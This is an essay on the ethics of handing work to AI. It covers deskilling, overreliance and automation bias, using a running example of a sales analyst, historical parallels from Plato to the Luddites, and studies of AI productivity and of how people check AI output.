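# The ethics of handing manual tasks to AI, and of relying on it

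## What it means to hand a task to AI, and to rely on it

Handing a task to AI means letting a computer system do some or all of the work that a person would otherwise have done. The system is now usually a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and then writes, codes, calculates and answers questions on request, generally faster than the person could. The ethical debate is about when the time saved justifies giving up practice at doing the work unaided, and when relying on the tool becomes a moral problem.

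In this debate, work done "by hand" is any work, physical or mental, that a person does without AI. A radiologist who reads a scan alone works by hand, and so does a student who struggles through a proof. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet also works by hand in this sense, which makes the distinction a little arbitrary, since the spreadsheet already does the arithmetic.

An ordinary example illustrates most of the distinctions. Every Friday, an analyst at a retail company writes a report on the week's sales. She collects figures from several systems, works out what has changed, asks around about why, and writes two pages for the managers. This used to take her four hours by hand, and now takes one hour with AI.

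### Three ways of using AI

The analyst could be using AI in quite different ways. She might write the report herself and ask the model for advice, such as whether a dip in one region looks like more than noise or what the managers are likely to ask. She can ignore the answer, and she probably doesn't save three hours this way. More often, AI does part of the task. It gathers the figures and drafts the summary, while she tracks down the causes and writes those paragraphs. Or AI does the whole task and she approves the result. She then spends her hour reading and checking, and if she cuts that to five minutes one Friday, nobody who receives the report can tell.

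Her skill depends on what the arrangement leaves her to do. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) look for skill in writing the instructions, judging the output and editing it. They review an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which 453 professionals did a writing task, and those with ChatGPT mostly used its text with little or no editing. The people who had scored worst on an earlier task improved the most, so being a good writer counted for less. In a study of medical billing by Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), software proposed codes for each patient's record and human coders accepted or rejected them. There, the experienced coders gained more, because they could judge a proposal faster. Approving output therefore takes skill whenever the approver has to tell good output from bad.

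### Offloading, reliance and what can follow

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside one's head, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. The analyst did this long before AI, whenever she wrote down a figure instead of remembering it. Reliance goes further: she relies on a tool when she acts on its output or lets it do part of the task. This isn't wrong in itself. For example, nobody thinks she should count the stock herself instead of relying on the company's sales database.

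Overreliance means relying on a tool when it is wrong, or relying on it more than its accuracy or one's own aims warrant. If the model attributes a fall in northern sales to a price rise that never happened, and she passes this on to the managers, she is overrelying in the familiar sense. She is also overrelying if every report is correct but she took the job to learn how the business works and has stopped learning it. A more accurate model would not help in that case, because the problem is that she relies on it more than her own aims warrant.

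Dependence is the inability to do a task acceptably without the tool. A worker who uses AI to write reports relies on it without depending on it if she can still produce a decent report in four hours, or even six, when the service is down. Companies can become dependent too. Crowston and Bolici describe a firm, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in 2023, whose accountants relied on highly automated accounting software until they could no longer carry out one of their own processes without it. The problem became apparent when the firm switched to a less automated system.

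Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or a workforce once had, because they stop practising it. The word also has an older use, which causes some confusion. Crowston and Bolici apply it to a job when the work left for humans demands less skill than the original work did. A job can change in this way on the day the software arrives, before the worker has lost any skill. Her skill may fade later because the new job gives her no occasion to use it.

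Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. The analyst has written hundreds of these reports by hand, but her successor, who starts next year, may never write one. The term comes from medicine, where people worry about it more for students than for experienced doctors. The Week's *'Deskilling'* quotes Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston hospital, as telling the New York Times, "We're increasingly calling it never-skilling."

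### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a task, then gives the same task to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the time horizon of the leading model of March 2026 at about 12 hours on software tasks, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

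Judged by length alone, a four-hour report is well within AI's reach. But the comparison is loose, because no manager would accept a weekly report that was right only half the time, and an explanation of why sales fell in the north is harder to check than whether a program runs. The measure is also shaky for very long tasks. Cotra pointed out that the test set had few such tasks and that the times humans would need for them were often guesses. The plausible range around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

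Models do worse at work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So the analyst who approves AI's report still has mistakes to catch, at least for now.

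Even with those limits, the range of work AI can do is new. Earlier machines took over lifting, stitching and, with the calculator, arithmetic. A model that can carry out a programming job of a day or more is doing work the programmer would have called thinking. Aniket Kittur, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people have never before had tools that "approximate the high level thinking of humans". In the weekly report, AI can take over the drudgery of gathering figures, and it now also offers an interpretation of them.

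### Older forms of the worry

Plato gave the worry its best-known early form in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue of about 370 BC. Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who has invented arithmetic, geometry and writing and presents them to King Thamus. Theuth promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge whether it helps or harms its users. He predicts that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and seem to know things they don't. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back. He still allows writing as a pastime and as a store of reminders for old age.

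Thamus seems to have been right about memory but to have missed what people would gain in exchange. The Week quotes The Atlantic's verdict that literacy "dulled feats of memory but created new powers of analysis". The charge of false wisdom is harder to judge, because it fits some readers but plainly not the many who learned their subject from books. The objection that a text cannot answer questions doesn't apply to chatbots, which can. The objections about lost practice and about seeming to know do apply to AI, and fluent answers to every question may well make the second problem worse.

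The Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, are wrongly remembered for hating technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes skilled artisans with specific grievances. In Nottinghamshire, stocking-makers objected to employers using wide frames to make cheap material that was cut up and sewn into stockings, instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. They also objected to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked shearing frames that needed less skill and gave a poorer finish. Falling wages and high food prices lay behind these grievances, at a time when wartime trade bans had closed foreign markets. The stocking frame itself was already more than 200 years old. In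 Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Binfield says that they "were totally fine with machines", as long as the machines made good cloth and were run by properly trained, decently paid people.

The Luddites lost. The government sent spies and thousands of soldiers against them, and the courts hanged some and transported others to Australia. Some employers made concessions on wages and the use of the machines, and the end of the trade bans removed part of the grievance. The evidence on whether the Luddites were right to fear the machines is mixed. Machinery did not ruin textile work in general, and Smithsonian magazine credits the stocking frame with helping the industry grow and creating many new jobs. But the Luddites feared for their own trades and pay, and events in a neighbouring trade suggest that this fear was reasonable. A handloom weaver in Bolton could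 expect six shillings a day in 1792. By 1826, with power looms spreading and the whole economy in a slump, he earned less than six shillings a week.

Harry Braverman, an American former coppersmith, shifted the argument from machines to managers in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He starts with a tinsmith who makes funnels. If the tinsmith has many to make, he cuts a pattern, marks out all the pieces, cuts them all, then rolls them all. Splitting the work into steps saves him time, and he is still a tinsmith. That changes when an employer gives each step to a different worker, none of whom can make a funnel.

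Employers divide jobs partly for speed and partly for control, but Braverman puts most weight on a reason that the mathematician Charles Babbage set out in 1832. An employer who hires one person for a whole job must pay that person for every hour at the rate for the hardest part. If he divides the job, he can pay for only the skill each part needs. Suppose the weekly report takes three hours of gathering figures and one hour of judgement, and someone able to do all of it costs £40 an hour. The report then costs £160. Giving the three hours to a clerk at £15 an hour cuts the cost to £85, although nobody works any faster. Replacing the clerk with AI saves most of the clerk's £45 as well. Braverman wrote, "Dividing the craft cheapens its individual parts," and he expected the principle to spread through every kind of work, until a few people held the knowledge and the rest did simple labour.

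Work in particular trades has often become less skilled, and Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, accepts that researchers have documented many compelling cases. Across the whole workforce, however, skill has tended to rise. Professional and technical workers grew from 4% of the American workforce in 1900 to 16% in 2000, while factory operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26% to 12%. Studies that measure skill more directly almost all find a modest rise, though low-skilled jobs have not disappeared. Braverman objected to figures like these, arguing for instance that a census misses how much a farm labourer knows. Adler thinks there is some truth in such objections, but not enough to show that skill has declined overall.

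Some of these criticisms apply only to a crude version of the thesis. As Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out, Braverman thought it too simple to say that work gets steadily more menial. *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, an essay written forty years after the book, makes the stronger criticism that he overlooked limits to deskilling, such as the difficulty of standardising services. That limit may be weaker now, because a language model can take on a customer's complaint or an untidy set of notes without anyone first reducing the work to a routine.

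### Four separate questions

Arguments about the weekly report tend to mix several questions. One is whether handing the report to AI is good for the analyst. She gains three hours but may lose some of her understanding of the business, so the answer depends on what she does with the hours and what she wanted from the job.

Handing a task to AI can benefit the person who does it while harming others. The managers may act on a wrong explanation, and a junior colleague who used to learn the business by gathering the figures loses that way of learning it. Averages easily hide such losses. Adler's figures show a workforce moving into more skilled occupations, but that shift doesn't help a particular craftsman whose trade disappeared.

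Even if the report is as good as ever, the managers are content and she spends her Friday afternoons well, someone may still think that something valuable has been lost, either because no person works out the report's contents any more or because she is slowly losing a capacity for judgement that matters beyond this one skill. Counting hours or errors could not settle that claim, so it needs a different kind of argument.

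Another question is who may decide whether and how a new tool is used. Thamus denied that an inventor could judge his own invention. The Luddites thought they should partly set the terms on which machines entered their trade, and their employers disagreed. An analyst who chooses to use AI is in a different position from one whose manager now allows her only an hour for the report, even if the two reports are identical. Having the right to choose doesn't make an analyst's choice a good one, and a manager who is right about the benefits might still owe her a say in the decision.

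## The argument from efficiency

The usual argument for letting the analyst hand over her report is that she has better things to do with those three hours. Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher, made the general point in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform "without thinking about them". He was objecting to the schoolroom advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only rarely and with fresh horses, and so should save for decisive moments.

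Whitehead's example was good mathematical notation, which lets a mathematician get through a chain of reasoning almost by eye. But a person who does algebra this way has usually practised it until it became easy, and can slow down to check a step that looks wrong. An analyst who has AI write her report also stops thinking about the task, but only because she no longer does it. Whitehead's remark is a good reason to spend less thought on routine work, but it doesn't settle whether she should do so by mastering the work or by handing it to AI.

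Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI does the task at least as well as the person would, and takes less of the person's time.
2. The person can spend the time saved on something better.
3. Professionals owe the people they serve the better method, even if it isn't the one they trained in.
4. AI lets people who never had the skill get the work done too.
5. Adults may skip work they dislike.
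6. A skill is worth keeping only while it still does needed work.

If all six claims are true, handing a task to AI wrongs nobody and gives up nothing worth keeping. Most critics grant some of the benefits, so the argument depends largely on the claim about skills and on whether the savings are real.

### Time, patients, access and preference

The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the best thing a person gives up to do it. Over 46 working weeks, three hours every Friday comes to 138 hours, or about three and a half full weeks of work. If the analyst spends them visiting stores, she may well learn more about the business than she did by copying figures. But the calculation also has to include what she learned from the copying, which is easy to leave out because it never appeared on a timesheet. The argument also assumes only that she can put the time to better use, and her employer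 may just ask for more reports.

The argument from duty to patients and clients is harder to reject, because a doctor's wish to stay sharp is a poor reason to miss a cancer. The Atlantic essay on deskilling that The Week quotes makes this argument about a study in which AI raised cancer detection rates by about 20%, calling its use there "plainly beneficial, regardless of whether individual clinicians became fractionally less sharp". In a programme that used to find 50 cancers, a gain of that size means finding ten more.

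Still, a doctor's duty is to use whichever method does the particular job better, and it isn't always obvious whether that is AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 unusually hard published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from searching online or asking colleagues, so the gap probably overstates AI's advantage over doctors in ordinary practice. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which AI assistance with colonoscopy did not improve detection.

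People who already have a skill tend to forget that AI can give others access to it. A shopkeeper who could never afford an analyst can now get a weekly sales report. Her alternative was no report, so it hardly matters that a good analyst would have written a better one, and she has no skill to lose. It is less clear how far AI closes the gap between novices and experts. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard study of 78 workers who used AI on tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but those furthest from the field did 13% worse than its experts at carrying out the work. That may be good enough for the shopkeeper, although she is badly placed to notice where the report falls short.

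Other studies differ on who gains most. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, cite research on coding and customer support in which weaker workers benefited more, as the weaker writers did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. They also cite a university debating competition in which stronger students benefited more because they made better use of the information AI gave them.

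An adult who hates writing cover letters needs no other justification for letting AI write them. This right to hand over disliked work covers a person's own affairs, but not an exam or a review that an editor requested because she wanted that particular reviewer's opinion.

### Whether an unneeded skill is worth keeping

None of this shows that people can do without the skill itself. *No, AI won't deskill students*, by the academic blogger carlolc, argues most directly that they often can. Carlolc wrote it after the University of Chicago announced in June 2026 that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

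According to this argument, students still need a skill if AI does the task badly, and those who don't acquire it will hand in bad work and get bad marks, which pushes them to learn. If AI does the task reliably well, they no longer need the skill, and losing it does them no harm. Hardly anyone can do long division with confidence any more, and carlolc thinks it would be odd to mourn this, since the need disappeared along with the ability. People redirected the effort they once put into arithmetic to harder mathematics and other things.

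carlolc admits a messier case, in which a student needs a skill but doesn't find out until it is too late to learn it. The essay blames this on teachers whose marking lets fluent, empty work pass, a failure much older than AI. There are also two exceptions. Some habits form most easily early in life, so schools should protect a few early stages from AI. And a few people, such as surgeons and pilots, must be able to carry on when the equipment fails, because nobody can learn to operate or fly in the middle of an emergency. Everywhere else, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to keep a skill.

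One objection is that people can't judge work they couldn't have produced. carlolc replies that judging and producing are different skills, since a good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one, and many football coaches were mediocre players. This is true, but even a mediocre player has played a lot of football. carlolc concedes that producing work is one way to train judgement and proposes another, which is to have students judge AI's work and correct them when they judge it badly. That might be enough, but the essay gives no evidence that it trains judgement as well as producing the work does.

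The dilemma also treats AI as either good at a task or not, but much of the trouble arises when AI is usually right. If it gets nineteen reports out of twenty right, somebody needs the skill to catch the twentieth, but the analyst will go months without noticing that she needs it. A skill can also matter for more than the task that exercises it. One reader replied to carlolc that machines that lift heavy weights haven't removed the benefit of lifting weights, and that writing essays may be the best way to develop abilities people use for other things. The Atlantic essay similarly concedes that the term paper "teaches a discipline that's hard to reproduce in conversation".

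So the sixth premise is too strong, and carlolc doesn't really hold it in that form. In the essay, carlolc accepts that people also value skills for independence, for pleasure and for their tie to a craft, but sets those reasons aside to discuss skills people still need for a practical purpose. The Atlantic's position, that "every advance has cost something", is easier to defend. On that view, the lost skill was worth having, and the question is whether people got something better in return.

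### What happened with calculators

Calculators are the best test of this, because researchers have studied them in classrooms for decades. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) combined the results of 54. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of both, students who used calculators got better at computation and problem solving, the opposite of what critics had predicted.

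How and when students use calculators matters, though. Most of the students in the studies Hembree and Dessart reviewed used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so they were still learning to calculate on paper. The results were good except in the fourth grade, when children are about nine, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington found clear improvement when calculators were part of both the teaching and the tests. When the tests excluded them, the results were mixed, though the students were no worse off for having used them. Work Shift, a publication about education and work, reports that mental arithmetic suffered when schools introduced calculators before children had learned the basics.

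These results support adding a tool to practice, but they are much weaker evidence that people can give up the practice, which is what carlolc uses calculators to argue. An adult who has forgotten long division spent months on it as a child, and none of these studies compared such adults with people who had never learned any arithmetic.

AI may differ from earlier tools. A calculator is almost never wrong, and the user has to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can take over composing the thought itself. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far, and cite as counterevidence a review of 57 studies in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. However, people in good cognitive health may be more likely to take up technology in the first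 place.

### How much time AI really saves

The best-known evidence against the savings is now mostly out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

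AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. The mistake about speed is more worrying, because most people who hand tasks to AI have only their own impression of how fast the work goes.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits, although neither estimate ruled out a small slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and put the saving at 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot.

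These figures are probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to their reluctance. The reluctance might be a sensible response to a tool that saves hours or the beginning of dependence, and METR's data can't distinguish the two.

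Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might now build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, but this saves her a lot of time only if she would otherwise have built it by hand.

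When AI speeds up one task, work can also pile up at a later stage. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If the share is 30% and AI doubles coding speed, the whole job still takes 85% as long as before. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million automated build and test runs, in which activity rose by 59% while the median team's throughput on the main version of its code fell by 7%. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, argues that no technology raises productivity unless firms also reorganise the work and train people.

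The most recent figures come from OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to hand over as much work as it can. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

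A success rate below half can still save time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and asking for it and checking the result take half an hour. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves an average of 1.38 hours of manual work and takes half an hour, for a net gain of about 53 minutes. At 25%, the gain falls to 15 minutes, and if asking and checking take a full hour, delegating loses 15 minutes. The calculation holds only if the researcher catches every failure. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop", and in October the company withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error.

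Those researchers still value the agents. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to them. At Anthropic, progress on well-defined benchmark tasks ran at 1.9 times its historical rate, and METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgement. Even so, it would be hard to deny in late 2026 that the savings are real. They are large when work is quick to check, but can disappear when checking takes a long time.

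### How a gain today can become a loss later

Even if AI saves the analyst time every week, it could leave her company worse off. Aouad and colleagues have a mathematical model of how this happens.

In its simplest version, a worker's input is the sum of her skill, her effort and the help she gets from AI. More input means more output, but each extra unit adds less than or the same as the one before. Effort is tiring, so she stops when another unit would cost her more than it adds. Call the level of input at which she stops *x\**. Her effort is then:

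effort = *x\** − skill − AI assistance (or zero, if that is negative)

Each unit of help from AI replaces a unit of a person's effort, until she makes none. At any given level of skill, her output stays the same or rises, so if her skill were fixed, AI could only help her.

Aouad and colleagues then let skill change. Effort makes a worker more likely to move up to a higher skill level, and she slips back at a steady rate whatever she does. In an invented example, a company has 100 analysts, each either a novice with a skill of 2 or an expert with a skill of 20. Each unit of input adds one unit of output up to 10, and half a unit after that. Effort costs 0.8 per unit, so nobody makes an effort to go beyond 10.

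Without AI, a novice puts in 8 units of effort for an output of 10. An expert's skill alone gives her an input of 20 and an output of 15. Each month, a novice has a 9% chance of becoming an expert (1% plus another 1% for each unit of effort), and an expert has a 9% chance of becoming a novice again. The numbers therefore settle at 50 novices and 50 experts.

Then the company brings in AI that supplies 8 units of help. The novices reach 10 without effort and produce what they did before. The experts now produce 19, and total output rises by 16%. But a novice who makes no effort has only a 1% chance of becoming an expert each month, so experts lose their skill faster than novices replace them. The number of experts falls until it settles at 10, and by then total output is 13% lower than before AI.

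| | Experts | Novices | Output per expert | Output per novice | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 1,250 |
| When AI arrives | 50 | 50 | 19 | 10 | 1,450 |
| In the long run | 10 | 90 | 19 | 10 | 1,090 |

AI did not reduce productivity at any skill level. Total output fell because there were fewer experts. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. This is also the messy case that worried carlolc. Expertise is still needed, since an expert produces almost twice as much as a novice, but a novice whose output has stayed at 10 has no reason to think anything is missing.

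The loss depends on how good the AI is. In the example, 2 units of help would raise output slightly even in the long run, and anything above about 11 would bring the total back over 1,250. Because AI is improving so fast, a company's output might recover fairly quickly, though the company would then have 10 experts instead of 50.

Whether this loss occurs also depends on the skill. Aouad and colleagues find no such loss when a skill fades slowly enough, and they expect it mainly with newly acquired and advanced skills. Their basic model assumes that workers don't think about their future skill, but they find that the same kind of loss can occur when workers do. In the example, the company could avoid the loss by training its novices some other way. The model shows that sensible choices can lead to a lasting loss, but not how often this happens.

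Aouad and colleagues describe a separate problem with AI that sometimes fails. For example, a worker with no skill may have to decide how hard to work before she knows whether AI has got the task right. If doing the whole task herself takes effort worth 0.2 and guarantees an output of 1, her net benefit is 0.8. She does better to do the work herself if AI is right 75% of the time, but to leave it to AI if it is right 85% of the time, so the more reliable tool lowers average output from 1 to 0.85. This is the reverse of carlolc's hope that AI's mistakes will keep people learning, and it happens because she doesn't bear the full loss from the errors. The problem goes away if she can see when AI has failed and adjust, but that takes skill. When Aouad and colleagues assumed that more skilled workers are better at checking AI's output, they found that a workforce can split, with skilled people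 continuing to practise where AI fails and the rest relying on it and falling further behind. That makes the promise of access look less secure for anyone who hopes to go on to learn the work.

### Which premises hold

The moral premises hold fairly generally. Adults may skip work they dislike when that choice is theirs to make, and professionals shouldn't give clients a worse result just to practice their own skills. People who could never do the work themselves benefit from being able to get it done, provided the mistakes they can't see have minor consequences.

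The factual premises have to be checked task by task. Whether AI does the job well enough and saves time depends mostly on how hard the result is to check, and whether the saved time goes to something better depends on who controls it. The claim that a skill is worth keeping only while people need it to get work done is a sensible default for something like long division, where the tool is nearly perfect and most people have learned the basics. It is a bad guide when AI is right often enough that people stop checking, or when future experts can only come from people who are novices now.

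By this argument, the analyst does nothing wrong by letting AI gather the figures. It is less clear whether AI should also write the paragraphs explaining why sales fell, because a wrong explanation is hard to spot and someone at the company has to stay good at spotting one.

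## How useful reliance becomes overreliance and dependence

A wrong explanation for falling sales does no harm if the analyst spots it before the managers read it. Each time she reads AI's work, she either accepts or rejects an answer that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible results:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
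| She rejects | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance and underreliance in this way and argues that underreliance can be just as harmful, though researchers have studied it less. Some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is far more accurate than they are. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis because it came from a machine fails the patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

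The table leaves out the other kind of overreliance, in which the AI's reports are all correct but the analyst has stopped learning the business. Because the reports are correct, the table puts her in the top left box every week.

### Why a good score proves little

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each review 100 AI explanations, 90 of which are right. Ana accepts them all. Ben checks each one and corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes, but he also wrongly rejects 6 correct explanations.

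| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right explanations accepted | 90 | 84 |
| Right explanations rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Mistakes accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Mistakes caught and corrected | 0 | 6 |
| Final score | 90 | 90 |

They get the same score, and Ana finishes much sooner. A colleague who works by hand and gets 80 right looks worse than both of them. Yet Ana has caught no errors, and her manager could not tell this from her score.

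The difference appears if the AI gets worse. Suppose the company opens shops in a country the model has little information about, and only 60 of the next 100 explanations are right. Ana's score falls to 60. If Ben still catches 60% of the mistakes and still rejects one right explanation in 15, he keeps 56 right ones and corrects 24 wrong ones, for a score of 80.

This doesn't mean Ana should have checked everything. If Ben spent half an hour on each of the first 100 explanations, he spent 50 hours without improving accuracy, which would be a waste on a low-stakes report. Accepting an answer unchecked can be reasonable if a person has good grounds to think the tool is accurate enough for the stakes and would find out if that changed, but Ana's problem is that she wouldn't find out.

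### How checking wears off

Few people decide to work like Ana from the start. Suppose AI gets 95% of the weekly reports right, and the analyst begins by checking each one thoroughly enough to catch any mistake. She still has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first ten weeks. If a check takes half an hour, she finds about one mistake for every ten hours of checking. The checking takes up her own time, while mistakes mostly hurt the managers, and every clean report makes skimming look more sensible.

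Checking is also a growing part of the work AI leaves to people. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people at an academic institute for about six months. They consulted AI most often on difficult tasks (74%), which are presumably also hard to check. The findings suggest that the bottleneck was moving from producing work to verifying it.

Some people do stay cautious. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), participants said they assumed an answer was wrong until they had checked it elsewhere. One of them stopped using language models to find research papers because sifting out the fake ones took as long as finding real ones. But these users were careful because they kept running into errors. They would probably be less careful with a more accurate model, because they would see fewer errors.

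Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots, in people who supervised autopilots and other automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews that research. It describes complacency as a failure to watch the machine closely enough, which happens when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can lead to errors of omission, as when the analyst overlooks a collapse in online orders because the AI's summary left it out, and errors of commission, as when she reports the price rise that never happened.

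Parasuraman and Manzey thought that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on what people pay attention to. They found both problems in experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling the analyst to be more careful is unlikely to help much. Their account also complicates the argument from efficiency, because if she uses the time AI saves her to do other work alongside the report, she creates the conditions in which complacency appears.

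Older automation rarely gave reasons for its output, whereas a language model can supply a paragraph of them. This gives people more to check, but they seem to check rather little. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often people looked at the sources that chatbots cited. ChatGPT's users checked the most, yet they clicked on sources only about 12% of the time. People were also mostly satisfied with the chatbots' answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate.

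People then miss errors, and their confidence no longer indicates whether they are right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

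People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the damage better. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it scored roughly 51% overall, slightly more than those who didn't. But their confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, much more than their accuracy did, and it did not fall detectably among people who had received more wrong answers.

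Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In a later experiment, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right, which may have weakened the effect but did not remove it. A chatbot that is wrong half the time is very unlike a leading model in late 2026, and participants who had found AI reliable elsewhere had reason to expect the same in a laboratory. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often AI misleads people, but better evidence that they often miss its mistakes.

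### What workers say about their own checking

At work, people usually know the subject better and have more at stake than they do with a puzzle. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents gave 936 examples of tasks and reported thinking critically about 59% of them. For most respondents, this meant making sure the result was good enough, for instance by running the code or comparing a leaflet for diabetic patients with the hospital's guidelines.

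Respondents also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The odds that they reported thinking critically about a task were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in AI's ability to do it, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. After adjusting for these ratings, the researchers detected no link between general trust in AI and reported critical thinking.

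Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation, so it does not show that trusting AI makes people careless or that skill protects them, though both may be true. People are probably most confident in AI on easy tasks, such as tidying up the grammar of an email, where there is less to think about.

The most common reason for not thinking critically was trust in AI or reliance on it, which 83 of the 319 respondents mentioned. Fifty-five thought the task was too trivial to bother, and 44 had no time. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting AI's answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject, so more careful habits would do little to help them.

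A survey like this can show what people believe about their own checking and what they think gets in the way, but not how often they miss mistakes, because respondents can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Lee and colleagues also found that respondents sometimes confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the result. And someone who uses AI's text unchanged may have thought hard about it first.

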